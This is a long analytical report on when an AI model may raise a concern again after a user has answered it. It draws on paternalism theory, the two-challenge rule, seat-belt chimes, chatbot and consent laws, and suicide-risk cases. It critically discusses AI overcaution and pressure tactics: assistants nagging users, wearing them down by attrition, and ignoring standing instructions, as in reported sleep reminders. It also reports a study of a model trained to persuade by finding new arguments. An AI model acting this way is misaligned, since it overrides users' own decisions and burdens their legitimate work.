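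How the assistant presents a reason also matters. Michael Cholbi, in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2017), argues that paternalists wrong people by substituting their own judgement for that of the people they mean to help, and that some paternalistic acts are worse than others because they supplant more of a person's rational powers. An assistant that says "The money runs out in month four and the launch is in month nine" leaves nearly all the judging to the user, while one that says "So you should wait" leaves her less of it. Holders of the new-reason view can accept this, but they then have to say that a new reason is necessary for asking again but not always sufficient.

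### An endless supply of arguments

A rule that demands a new reason works almost as well as a limit on a human adviser, because he soon runs out of things to say or the nerve to say them. The rule may hardly work on a language model. As Jones and Bergen point out, models produce arguments quickly and with little effort, and draw on far more information than any one person has. They also face none of the social and emotional discomfort that restrains people, so a model could go on arguing for a weak position when a person would be too embarrassed to continue.

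*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of what a model can do under a rule like this one. The researchers trained a small language model to persuade another model, which played people with various kinds of resistance in 120 test scenarios. The simulated person stayed undecided while waiting for "substantive new information", and could end the conversation if the persuader was repeating itself. Using the same tactic more than twice without progress was supposed to make the simulated person permanently resistant to it. The trained model won full acceptance in 52.5% of conversations, against 25.8% for the best untrained one. Rejections were rare for every system, between 4.2% and 10.8%, so most of the difference lay in how many conversations ended without a decision.

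These were simulated people following instructions, and the researchers chose the threshold for repetition, so the percentages are weak evidence about human users. But the result suggests that a penalty for repetition needn't hold back a persuader that is good at finding something else to say. The training reward also gave the persuader three points for a full yes and took one away if the other party was still undecided, which is a poor incentive for an assistant that is supposed to let people make up their own minds.

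Giving a new reason each time doesn't guarantee fairness either. Suppose there are twenty true reasons for resigning and twenty against, all of about the same weight, and an assistant raises the subject ten times, each time with a different reason against. Although it never repeats itself or says anything false, the woman ends up with a badly lopsided picture, and a friend who did this would seem to be campaigning against her resignation.

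### What counts as a material change

The view therefore needs a stricter definition of what counts as new. A material change is a new fact, risk or step that could reasonably alter the user's decision, but each part of that definition needs refining before an assistant could apply it.

It helps to check first whether the assistant could have made the point when it originally raised the concern. New businesses often earn less than their founders expect, but that was also true when the woman asked for her letter. If the assistant left it out then, it shouldn't bring it up when she asks for website copy. This check rules out most of the reasons a model could keep producing, because rewordings and general arguments draw on what it already had. It leaves only points based on information that has entered the conversation since, such as her figures, the supplier's demand or her decision to cash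 out the pension.

The rule that asking again needs a new reason has to have an exception for the assistant's mistakes. If the assistant forgot to mention that an early pension withdrawal may bring a large tax bill, it should tell the user and admit that it should have done so earlier. The user shouldn't have to pay the tax because the assistant was following a rule. But an assistant that keeps making this admission in the same conversation is abusing the exception.

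A point can be a new reason to ask again even if the user could already have known it. In the clearest case, the woman supplied both the four months and the nine months, so she could have put them together herself. Marshall counts pointing out the implications of reasons that someone already accepts as a form of persuasion, and this can be as valuable to her as a new fact. It is better to ask whether her answer is likely to have taken the point into account than whether she could have known it. When she said that she had thought about her savings, there was no budget, so she can hardly have been talking about the gap. If she had replied, "I know I'll be short for five months and my sister is lending me the money", she would learn nothing from the same calculation.

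The point should also be relevant to the current step. The gap matters to a page that announces a launch date, since she might want to change the date before customers see it, but not to a paragraph about her qualifications. The tax on her pension matters a great deal when she asks for help with the withdrawal form, but raising it while she is choosing a business name would mostly make her impatient. The same risk can therefore become relevant at a later step even though it hasn't changed.

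A new fact also has to be significant enough to justify asking again, because long projects produce new facts constantly. A revised budget might show the money lasting 3.8 months instead of four, which is new and relevant but not worth an interruption. The reason she gave for her decision is the best guide to what could change it. If she is relying on her sister's loan, a slightly larger shortfall matters little, but a message from her sister backing out removes the basis for her decision. "I've thought about it" doesn't include a reason, so the assistant has to guess what would matter to a reasonable person in her position. A specific first question would have helped here too, because her answer would show which later facts are worth mentioning.

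A weakness of all these tests is that the model that produces an argument also judges whether it is new enough. A fluent model could describe its fifth rewording as an important development. One partial safeguard is to make the assistant begin with what has changed, such as "Your supplier now wants payment in advance". If it can only open with "I just want to make sure you've considered", it has no new reason to ask again. The user can apply the same check, so she can at least see when the assistant is breaking the rule.

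Careless answers are a problem for this view, as they are for the one-warning view, especially when the stakes are high. Suppose the assistant gives a full and clear warning about the pension, and the woman answers "yeah, whatever, send it". Nothing has changed since the warning, so under the new-reason view the assistant should send the form, even if the withdrawal can't be reversed. If her tone counted as a new fact, any impatient reply would justify another question, and repeated questions make people impatient.

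## The view that persistence should rise with the stakes

The woman who answers "yeah, whatever, send it" has already had a clear warning about her pension, and nothing has changed since. The assistant should therefore send the form, whether the rule is to warn once or to wait for a new reason. Many people would hesitate. If a friend watched her sign away her retirement money with a shrug and kept quiet only because he had already mentioned the tax, they would probably think he had let her down. On the view that persistence should rise with the stakes, they would be right. How often an adviser may return to a concern depends on how bad the harm would be, how soon it would come and whether it could be undone, and silence after one warning can be neglect if the harm is grave, near and permanent.

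One argument for this view is that a second question about a pension takes about as long to answer as a second question about a font but could prevent far more harm. Let *c* again be the burden of answering one more prompt, *H* the harm the user would otherwise suffer, and *p* the chance that the prompt prevents it. The prompt is worth its burden when *p* × *H* is greater than *c*, so a large *H* can justify a prompt that probably won't prevent the harm.

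The same calculation also limits persistence, because *p* falls with repetition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first prompt has a one in five chance of preventing the harm, that this chance halves with each further prompt, and that answering each one burdens the user by one unit. If the harm is 10 units, the first prompt is worthwhile and the second only breaks even. If the harm is 1,000 units, eight prompts are worthwhile and the ninth isn't. Making the harm a hundred times worse justifies about seven more prompts, which is a lot for one conversation but far fewer than a hundred times as many.

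But the sum leaves out how a prompt prevents the harm. If the woman keeps her pension because she is sick of the questions, that counts as a success. Defenders of this view therefore need a way to tell whether persistence is protecting her decision or overriding it.

### Checking a choice and opposing it

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism from hard in *Harm to Self* (1986). A soft paternalist interferes with a dangerous choice only when it isn't voluntary, or for just long enough to find out whether it is. A hard paternalist will also interfere, for the person's own good, with a choice that is informed and voluntary. Feinberg accepted only the soft version. Mill's bridge example fits that version, since a man who doesn't know that the bridge is unsafe hasn't chosen to risk falling.

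Feinberg's earlier paper *Legal Paternalism* (1971) has an example closer to the pension case. A patient asks a doctor for a drug, and the doctor tells him it will damage his health. If the patient insists that the drug is harmless, he is wrong about a fact and hasn't agreed to the damage. If he replies that he knows about the damage and thinks the pleasure is worth it, he may be foolish, but he has chosen to accept the damage.

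"Yeah, whatever, send it" could mean that the woman weighed the tax and accepted it, or that she stopped reading at the word "pension". The assistant can find out with one more question if it's the right one, such as "You'd owe tax on this and, under your plan, you couldn't put the money back. Is that how you understand it?" If she says yes, the assistant has learned what it needed to know. Asking "But do you really think this is wise?" would only express disagreement, without checking what she understands.

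Feinberg also thought that the graver a risk is and the harder it would be to reverse, the more voluntary a choice has to be before other people should simply accept it. A shrug is enough when the user is choosing a font, but when the decision concerns her pension, it is reasonable to want some sign that she knows what she is giving up. This version of the stakes view is more defensible than the arithmetic because it calls for better evidence that the user understands, without giving the assistant extra turns to argue against a choice she does understand.

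Feinberg was writing about what the law may force people to do, and a question forces nobody, so one could object to applying his argument here. A friend may argue with someone's informed choice once, and perhaps twice, without doing anything wrong. But if he keeps arguing after she has shown that she understands, he is relying on something other than information, and the larger the decision, the less he should want to change her mind that way.

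### The two-challenge rule

Pilots and doctors have a drill for raising a concern more than once. Guttman, in *The Two Challenge Rule*, a training video for health workers, traces it to the army aviation manual. It works like this:

1. A crew member who sees an unsafe action calls it out.
2. If the other person doesn't respond, the crew member calls it out again.
3. If there is still no response, the crew member may take over that person's critical duties to make the aircraft safe.

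In a hospital, the last step becomes a "hard stop", which any staff member may call when a patient's life or limb is at risk.

The rule is meant to overcome deference. KevinMD (2013), a medical blog, discussed it after the crash of an Asiana Airlines 777 drew attention to how hierarchy can stop people in a cockpit from speaking up. The same happens in operating theatres, where a trainee may notice a mistake and say nothing because the person making it is a consultant. Anaesthesia courses teach the rule to give trainees both a script and permission to speak up.

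There is some evidence that the teaching works. In 2009, Pian-Smith, Simon and Minehart reported that a training session improved how residents (doctors still in specialist training) spoke up to other physicians in simulated obstetric cases. This doesn't show that patients came to less harm, or how often the residents' concerns were correct. It is also much easier to contradict a senior colleague in a simulation than in a real case.

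The rule fits the woman's case badly, though people sometimes cite it as a precedent for asking twice about anything serious. She responded, so there would be no second challenge under the rule as Guttman describes it. She is also risking her own money, whereas a co-pilot's life and the passengers' lives are at stake, and a surgeon's patient cannot object. The last step, taking over critical duties, fits worst, because an assistant that did this would be deciding whether she may leave her job.

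The problem the rule solves is also the opposite of the one this report covers, since trainees challenge too little because they are afraid to. Language models have no such reluctance, as Jones and Bergen noted about arguments in general, so an assistant doesn't need a rule to get it to ask twice.

But the order of the steps is worth copying. After two challenges, a crew member using the rule does something different or, if the matter turns out to be minor, drops it. If an assistant has warned a user twice and she hasn't shown that she noticed, a third identical warning is unlikely to do better. The assistant could put the risk at the top of the reply instead of the bottom, or hold back the one step that can't be undone until she has answered.

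### Seat belts

Cars have the longest record of machines that remind people about a deadly risk. In the United States, most cars of the 1974 model year had an ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and many disconnected it. Before the end of 1974, Congress barred regulators from requiring the interlock or a warning sound longer than eight seconds. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025), a rule from the national road-safety agency, the basic requirement since then has been a sound of four to eight seconds for the driver alone.

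Some carmakers chose to do more than regulators could require. *Effectiveness of Ford's Belt Reminder System in Increasing Seat Belt Use* (Williams, Wells and Farmer, 2002) found that 76% of drivers observed in Fords with a chime that recurred for several minutes wore their belts, against 71% in Fords without it. The two groups of drivers may have differed in other ways, but according to NHTSA, later research also found that reminders get unbuckled people to buckle up. By the 2022 model year, about 93% of new vehicles had a warning sound for the front seats that lasted at least 90 seconds. The public that had rebelled against the interlock put up with a sound more than ten times as long as the law allowed regulators to require in 1974.

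Congress repealed the eight-second limit in 2012. Under the January 2025 rule, an unbuckled driver or front passenger will hear a warning for at least 30 seconds when the car starts. Once the car is moving at 10 kilometres an hour or more, the sound continues until the belt is fastened. The agency first proposed a sound that continued until the person buckled up, even in a stationary car, and added the speed threshold later. People can therefore wait out the warning in a parked car but not on the road, which is very close to what the stakes view recommends. These requirements are not compulsory yet. NHTSA (2026), in an interim rule with the same title, accepted that carmakers needed longer to redesign and test their systems and moved the deadline for both front and rear seats to 1 September 2028.

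The expected benefits are small. NHTSA estimates that the whole rule, including new warnings for the rear seats, will save about 50 lives and prevent more than 500 injuries a year. The endless sound for the front seats accounts for about 22 of those lives, while some 8,400 unbelted people in the front outboard seats die each year. The gain is small partly because nearly all cars already have a long reminder, so the estimate covers only the effect of making it endless. People who are still unbuckled after 90 seconds of chiming have presumably heard it. The agency also warns that a sound can be so intrusive that people find a way to disable it.

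Seat belts, then, are a good argument for persistence but an awkward one for defenders of reflection. The chime gives a driver no new information after the first second and works by being annoying, which makes it a clear case of persuasion by attrition. Most people accept it anyway because a belt cuts a car driver's risk of dying in a crash by about 48%, on the agency's figures, and fastening it takes only a moment. *L*, the burden of giving in, is close to zero for the driver, whereas the woman would have to give up a business she has planned for months. The car also has a sensor that detects whether the belt is fastened, while an assistant has nothing comparable for determining whether someone ought to resign.

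### Laws that require repeated reminders

Some legislators also want chatbots to be persistent. Their laws mostly cover companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, rather than assistants that draft resignation letters.

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. The signed text (LegiScan, *CA SB243*) requires companies to remind users they know are under 18 that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break, at least every three hours of continuing conversation. An earlier draft, as summarized by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required companies to remind adults too that the chatbot isn't human.

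On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which will soon end the three-hour reminder. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI and allege that the chatbot gave him information about methods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). OpenAI publicly supported the bill. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies will instead have to give children "usage reminders", at no specified interval, and tell them that they are talking to an AI, repeating that notice periodically in long conversations. By default, children will also have to stop after one hour in a single session and two hours in a day, and only a parent can change those limits.

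National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that most of its duties begin on 1 July. As written, the law therefore leaves California with no compulsory break reminder for the first half of 2027. The larger change is from reminding children to stopping them. American car regulation moved in the opposite direction, replacing an interlock with a chime. The difference makes sense on Feinberg's account, because adults presume that a 13-year-old's choices are less fully voluntary than a driver's.

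New York's law covers adults as well as children. New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires the operator of an AI companion to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must do so at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and then at least every three hours while the conversation continues. The law does not require operators to suggest a break. It took effect in November 2025, and Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law excludes systems that businesses use solely for customer service or employee productivity, as the law firm Nelson Mullins points out.

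China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). They apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, and they exclude work assistants. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes a required reminder after every two consecutive hours of use for users who show signs of excessive dependence or addiction. By that summary, the duty covers fewer users than New York's notice but requires more frequent reminders.

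Other states do not require notices at fixed intervals. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* compares 2025 US chatbot laws and notes that Maine required a clear notice but set no frequency. Utah required one before a person uses the chatbot and again whenever the person asks whether it is an AI. Utah's rule is the closest to a conversation between two people, because the chatbot gives the information when the person asks for it.

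Legislators hope these notices will prevent deception and curb excessive use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but it is unclear whether they do. The seat-belt research is little help, because it is harder to observe whether a lonely person has been reminded of something useful than whether a belt is fastened. California will require companies to test every two years whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. A company could pass that test with a reminder that every child dismisses. People may also learn to ignore any message that appears on a timer.

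The reminders could also do harm. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults using a companion chatbot credited it with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts. These are self-reports and don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Still, if even some of them are right, a reminder to take a break could interrupt a user while the chatbot is helping her through suicidal thoughts.

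A timer is a crude way to track stakes, because three hours of planning a fantasy novel trigger the same reminder as three hours of despair. The same laws impose separate duties for real danger, which begin when a user mentions suicide or self-harm. Those duties are a better model for the stakes view than the reminders are.

### Misjudged stakes

An assistant that asks more often when the stakes are high has to know when they are high, and it usually has very little information. A user who asks for a pension form, for example, may also have a second pension, a husband's salary and an inherited house that the assistant doesn't know about.

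Even an assistant that judges fairly well will raise mostly false alarms if real disasters are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 users ask for help cashing out a pension and 500 of them are making a grave mistake. The assistant spots 80% of these mistakes and wrongly suspects 20% of everyone else. It will then persist with 400 people who need it and 1,900 who don't, or nearly five people bothered unnecessarily for each one it might help. That could still be worthwhile if the mistake is ruinous and each person gets one short extra question, but five extra questions each would be much harder to defend.

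Stakes are also easy to inflate. Leaving a job can lead to debt and then to losing a home, and an assistant that follows such chains will find a possible catastrophe in nearly any plan. Claude's reminders to go to bed show how easily this happens, since lack of sleep really is bad for people. It would help to count only harms that are fairly likely to follow from the step the user is about to take. The pension withdrawal passes that test, but the website copy doesn't, even if one can imagine it leading to serious harm.

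The assistant is even less likely to see the harms of not acting. The woman may be leaving because her manager screams at her, or because the work is making her ill. An assistant that doesn't know this may think it cautious to suggest that she wait a year. If it considers only the risks of resigning, it will overestimate how much its persistence could help her.

One factual question can solve much of this problem. "Is this your only retirement money?" takes a few seconds to answer, and the answer may show that a case that seemed frightening is ordinary. An assistant that suspects high stakes has good reason to ask before it warns the user a second time.

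### Why pressure is worse when more is at stake

A deeper problem with matching pressure to stakes is that higher stakes also make it more important that the decision is the person's own. Someone nagged into a different font loses nothing that matters, but an assistant that nags her out of starting a business shapes the next ten years of her life without giving her a reason to change her mind.

A user gives in when *n* × *c* is greater than *L*. *L* is large for an important plan, so an assistant trying to wear her down would have to press hardest on the plans she cares about most. The users who gave in would tend to be tired, anxious or reluctant to argue, and there is no reason to think they would also have the worst plans.

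Defenders of the view can answer that some pressure is easier to justify because its effect is temporary and reversible. If the woman puts off the withdrawal until Monday because the assistant was tiresome on Friday, she can still withdraw the money on Monday. If she sends the form on Friday, she may never get the money back. This argument seems right for a delay of a few days if nothing depends on Friday, though she may need the money by then for a deposit on a lease. It doesn't justify a campaign to make her abandon the plan.

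So when the stakes are high, it is usually better for the assistant to ask more carefully than to ask more often. It can name the one consequence she couldn't reverse, check that she understands it, and suggest calling the pension provider, who will know the terms of her plan. If she understands and still wants to go ahead, the size of the risk doesn't justify raising it again. This concedes quite a lot to the other views, but it still differs from them in holding that a careless "yes" is enough to settle the choice of a font but not a decision about a pension.

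### Suicide risk and doubtful capacity

Everything so far rests on the assumption that a person who has answered a concern knows her own mind, but sometimes there is good reason to doubt it. Suppose the woman, while working on her budget, writes, "If this fails, I don't want to be here any more." The assistant asks what she means, and she replies, "Forget it, what's next on the list?"

The assistant should have let it go if she had brushed off a question about savings this way, but it shouldn't here, because someone who is thinking about suicide may deny it out of shame or because she doesn't want anyone to stop her. Suicidal feelings often pass, and death can't be reversed. In his drug example, Feinberg considered a patient who wants the drug precisely because it will harm him. He thought others should presume that such a choice isn't voluntary until they have strong evidence that it is.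 The assistant would usually presume that an acknowledgement settles the matter, but here it should presume the opposite.

Asking again also seems less risky than people fear. Dazzi and colleagues (2014), in *Does Asking about Suicide and Related Behaviours Induce Suicidal Ideation?*, reviewed 13 studies and found none in which asking led to a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts. Humans asked the questions, mostly in clinics and research projects, so the finding may not fully apply to a chatbot. It still weakens the argument that the assistant should say nothing in case asking puts the idea into her head.

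What the assistant says still matters. Pasting the same helpline number under every reply would be unhelpful repetition, and a user might reasonably feel that the assistant was protecting itself. It would do better to set the budget aside and ask directly whether she is thinking of killing herself, whether she is safe, and whether someone is with her. If she explains that she only meant she would move abroad, the assistant can accept that and return to the budget. Answering a few unnecessary questions is a small burden compared with the harm that could follow if the assistant missed a real risk of suicide.

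If the danger looks real, asking more questions is not enough, and the laws on companion chatbots require something like the last step of the two-challenge rule. Under California's new law, a company that sees a credible and imminent threat of suicide by a child must notify a linked parent (unless that could put the child in serious danger) or offer a direct connection to a crisis line. Latham & Watkins report that Chinese providers must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is in danger, and the firm's examples include major property loss as well as suicidal intent. Including property loss would be risky if the rule spread to ordinary assistants, because a provider could treat the woman's pension as an emergency and tell her family about it.

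Capacity is the more general issue, and England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 is a useful guide because it ties capacity to a particular decision at a particular time. A person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a decision. Under the Act, an unwise decision doesn't by itself show a lack of capacity. Without that safeguard, anyone who disagreed with her resignation could cite it as proof that she lacked capacity.

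Philosophers disagree about whether the test should become stricter as the risk grows. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that it should, much as Feinberg did for voluntariness. Critics find it odd that the same patient could then be competent to accept a safe operation but not to refuse it, although she would be thinking about the same facts. An assistant with a sliding standard could similarly accept every cautious answer at once and question every bold one. One protection is to require some sign of impairment apart from the decision itself, such as confusion, intoxication or several nights without sleep.

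OpenAI's example of the sleepless user who wants to fly to Iceland meets that requirement, so the assistant may hold back the flights even if he says he has thought about it. It can't diagnose him, but it doesn't need to. States like his often pass, which is a reason to postpone anything that can't be undone and to involve someone who can see him in person. The same goes for a user who is plainly drunk at two in the morning and wants the pension form sent, since the form can wait until ten. If she is sober by then, understands what she would lose and still wants it sent, the assistant should send it.

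## The view that limits should be fixed in advance

All the rules so far leave the assistant to judge how long to persist. It has to decide whether the user took in the warning, whether a fact is new enough to mention, and how much harm a pension withdrawal could do. On a fourth view, whoever is asking the questions is a poor judge of when to stop, so someone else should set the limit beforehand. The user could tell the assistant how much questioning she wants, or a general rule could set the limit for everyone.

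Even a well-meaning asker has trouble judging this, because he doesn't have to answer the questions and tends to consider them one at a time. One more question nearly always seems worth asking if it takes five seconds and might save a pension, but the woman who is leaving her job has to answer all of them.

A limit she knows about also makes it harder to wear her down, because it lowers *n*, the number of further requests she expects. Suppose each answer burdens her by one unit and postponing her business would burden her by six. Postponing is the smaller burden if she expects ten more questions, but not if she knows the assistant may ask only once more. With only one question left, she can answer it on its merits. A secret limit would not have this effect, since she would still expect ten questions. Even a public limit won't prevent empty assurances, since she may give one to avoid a single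 question.

### Limits that users set

A user can set a limit in at least four ways. She can close a subject by saying "do not ask again". She can snooze it until a date she picks herself, unlike with Instagram's "Not Now" ("ask me about savings on Friday, when I've seen the figures"). She can choose a level of challenge, such as harsh criticism of the budget and none of the website copy. Or she can ask the assistant to hold her to a goal, such as saving a year's expenses before she resigns.

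Designers have recommended such controls for some time. In its guidelines for AI systems, Microsoft advises making unwanted services easy to dismiss or ignore and letting users "globally customize" what a system monitors and how it behaves. The European Union may soon require something similar for AI agents that shop on a person's behalf. The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 that would let consumers choose whether to confirm all of an agent's contracts, some of them or none, according to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026). A woman furnishing an office might ask to confirm only orders above a certain price.

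This works well for purchases because she can describe them in advance. She can't list the risks she hasn't thought of, and those are the ones most worth hearing about. If she writes "do not ask again about money" on Monday, she probably isn't thinking of a supplier who will demand payment in advance on Thursday. When she closes a subject, a sensible default would be for the assistant to stop all questions about her decision but remain free to state a new fact once. She could still ask for complete silence, though an assistant shouldn't treat even that request as covering a remark about suicide.

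The controls also have to work, and users have to find them. Standing instructions failed to stop the sleep reminders for some Claude users. The Digital Fairness Act would let adults switch off addictive features in apps. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, objected in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* that an "off" switch hidden in the settings puts all the responsibility on the user. Her group wants addictive features to stay off until a user explicitly agrees to them.

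Her objection applies to assistants too, since someone who gets a third reminder at one in the morning is unlikely to go looking through menus. The remedy applies less well, because if reflection prompts stayed off until people asked for them, those who most needed a warning about their pension would often not think to ask. It seems better to start with one clear prompt and let the user ask for more or fewer in the conversation itself. According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission's proposal would similarly require an easy way to opt out in every marketing email to existing customers.

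### Ulysses contracts

A request to be held to a goal is unusual because the user is asking for persistence. The classic example is in the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to discuss why a rational person might restrict his own later choices. In psychiatry, a "Ulysses contract" is an advance instruction in which a patient with, for example, bipolar disorder asks her doctors to treat her during a future episode even if she refuses at the time.

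Suppose that in March the woman told her assistant, "Don't let me resign until I've saved a year's expenses. Push back if I try." In June, after a bad meeting, she asks for the letter. The assistant reminds her of the goal, she brushes it off, and it reminds her again. The same words would be nagging if the assistant had invented the goal. She may find them just as irritating here, but the judgement behind them is her own. She also chose what the assistant should push back on and when. If it took her request as permission to question her website copy, it would again be imposing its own concerns.

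It is harder to decide whether she may cancel the request in June. If one irritable word is enough, the request fails on the kind of evening she made it for. But if she can't cancel it, the assistant is putting her earlier wishes ahead of her present ones, even though she now knows things she didn't know then, perhaps that the job has begun to make her ill.

Odysseus had an easier case. He knew what the song would do to his judgement, needed the ropes only until the ship had passed the island, and lost very little by staying tied up. His crew had stopped their ears with wax, so no plea could move them, but they also couldn't have heard him warn of a rock ahead. Any limit that can't be argued with has this defect. The problem is worse for a savings goal with no end date, because it could bind her for years and she might have good reasons to abandon it.

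A reasonable compromise is to let her cancel, but only if she means to. "Ugh, just write it" could mean that she has dropped the goal or is merely in a bad mood. The assistant can ask, "In March you wanted me to hold you to a year's savings. Do you want to drop that?" If she says yes, it should write the letter. In Holton's terms, this is closer to recalling a resolution than to reopening it.

Some people will want more than that. In March she could also have specified that cancelling takes effect only the next morning. When the assistant is only drafting a letter, this delay does little harm but also binds her only loosely, because she can write the letter herself in five minutes or open another assistant. If the assistant controls her email or the pension form, the delay is harder to get around, so it needs an end date and an exception for new facts, such as a deposit due that evening.

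Users can also make the opposite contract. A user who expects to lose her nerve the night before she resigns may tell the assistant not to ask whether she is sure. An assistant that became more persistent as the stakes rose would be inclined to ask anyway because resigning is a serious step, but that is also why she gave the instruction.

### Laws on asking again

General rules about repeated requests are older than settings for AI, and most concern companies that want consent, money or a sale. Several set a waiting period after a refusal.

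The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms designated by the Commission. Article 5(2) requires them to get a user's consent before combining her personal data across services, among other things. If she refuses or withdraws consent, a gatekeeper may not repeat its request for the same purpose "more than once within a period of one year", according to the text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*. Read literally, that seems to allow one repeat during the year. The Commission and the EU's board of data protection authorities have since published draft guidelines for comment (European Commission and EDPB, 2025). According to Digital Watch's *Public consultation*, the draft takes a stricter reading, under which a gatekeeper may not repeat the request within the year at all, even in slightly altered form. This would prevent gatekeepers from avoiding the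 limit by rewording a request, although somebody would still have to decide which alterations are slight.

California's privacy law sets a similar limit. When a consumer opts out of the sale or sharing of her personal information, the business must wait at least 12 months before asking her to opt back in.

In its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the European Commission proposed that a website whose visitor refuses cookies must wait at least six months before asking again for the same purpose. The proposal isn't law, and it is separate from the omnibus on AI rules that took effect in July 2026. In *Competition Law in the Digital Age* (2026), written in March, Slaughter and May expected negotiations between the EU institutions later that year and formal adoption around mid-2027.

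The six-month and one-year waits apply to much the same kind of question, so neither can be uniquely right. They may still be useful, because a company can program a date and a regulator can check it, which is much easier than judging whether the twelfth request was respectful.

American debt-collection rules count contacts instead. They presume that a collector is breaking the ban on harassment if he calls more than seven times in seven days about a particular debt, or calls again within seven days of speaking to the person about it. Either side can rebut a presumption with evidence, so seven isn't a strict maximum. If a debtor tells the collector in writing to stop, he may then contact her only for a few purposes, such as confirming that he will stop or telling her that he intends to take a specific legal step. This is a complete stopping rule because the debtor can end the calls and the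 collector can still contact her about a new and serious step.

Other laws address repetition without setting a number. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans "persistent and unwanted solicitations by telephone, fax, e-mail or other remote media", except where national law allows them to enforce a contract. The Digital Services Act is weaker on this point than people sometimes think. Article 25 forbids online platforms to deceive or manipulate users through interface design. Its third paragraph, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, lets the Commission issue guidelines on certain practices, including, in point (b), repeatedly asking a user to "make a choice where that choice has already been made".

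*New research shows online platforms use manipulative design to influence users*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, gives a good example of that practice. When a user turns off Snapchat's notifications, the app shows a pop-up every couple of days asking her to allow them. EDRi says Article 25 specifically mentions this as a form of manipulation. That slightly overstates the law, since Article 25 only names repeated requests as a subject for guidance, and a regulator would still have to show that the pop-up met the general test. Article 25 also doesn't apply to practices that the consumer directive or EU data protection law already covers, so it excludes many consent requests.

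### Nagging in the Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act would fill part of this gap. It would replace the 2005 directive but keep its list of banned practices, according to the explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Article 10 uses wording from the Digital Services Act but would apply to every trader with an online interface. An annex would list designs that are unfair in all circumstances.

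Nagging appears to be on the list. Mediafax reports in *Abonamente greu de anulat, reduceri false și notificări înșelătoare* that one of ten entries in the draft Euronews saw before publication was repeatedly pressing consumers to change a choice they had already made. Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) refers to the same entry more loosely as nagging pop-ups. Mediafax's wording is closer to the everyday sense of nagging than the definitions from interface research are, because it applies only once the person has chosen. Mediafax also points out that authorities would no longer have to prove harm case by case, which is the main attraction of a fixed rule.

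Fixed lists go out of date, so the Commission would be able to add designs to them without new legislation. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* and want it to cover offline practices too. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, there will probably be a dispute over how far the Commission may extend outright bans this way.

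None of this is binding yet. The European Parliament and the member states still have to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. The Commission could then fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

The act probably would not apply to an assistant that keeps asking about savings. Article 10 concerns interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or distort their economic behaviour. Sibony and colleagues point out that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. A reminder to close the laptop might conceivably fall within the proposal, but resigning from a job isn't a consumer transaction.

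The proposed right to switch off addictive features wouldn't help her much either. Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026) mentions "persistent prompts" among those features, but only as designs that encourage excessive or compulsive spending, and an assistant that urges someone to keep her pension does the opposite. Legal 500 notes that the right would cover notifications only if they are unconnected to the consumer's own activity, and a question about savings during work on a resignation letter is plainly connected to it.

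### Limits built into software

Software can also enforce a limit without a regulator. Snapchat can keep showing its pop-up because the app controls its own screen. But a website has to request a visitor's location through the browser, which can block repeat requests, so the website doesn't control how often the visitor is asked. Phones can limit requests from apps in the same way.

A chat has no such intermediary, because one company usually supplies both the model and the interface. The company could still have the model generate the replies while a small program outside it records the concerns the user has closed and removes any prompt that returns to one of them. A user who said "do not ask again" would then rely on that program rather than on the model to retain her instruction through a long conversation.

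A browser can easily recognize repeated requests for a location because they are all the same, but a conversational AI can raise the same concern in different words. A program that looked for the word "savings" would miss "financial cushion" and would also block a harmless question about the opening balance in her budget. To avoid these errors, it would need another model to judge whether two sentences express the same concern. That would bring back some of the discretion the limit was supposed to remove, although the second model would have no part in the argument about whether she should resign. A limit on the total number of prompts is cruder, but the AI couldn't avoid it by rewording them.

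### Whether these rules fit reflection prompts

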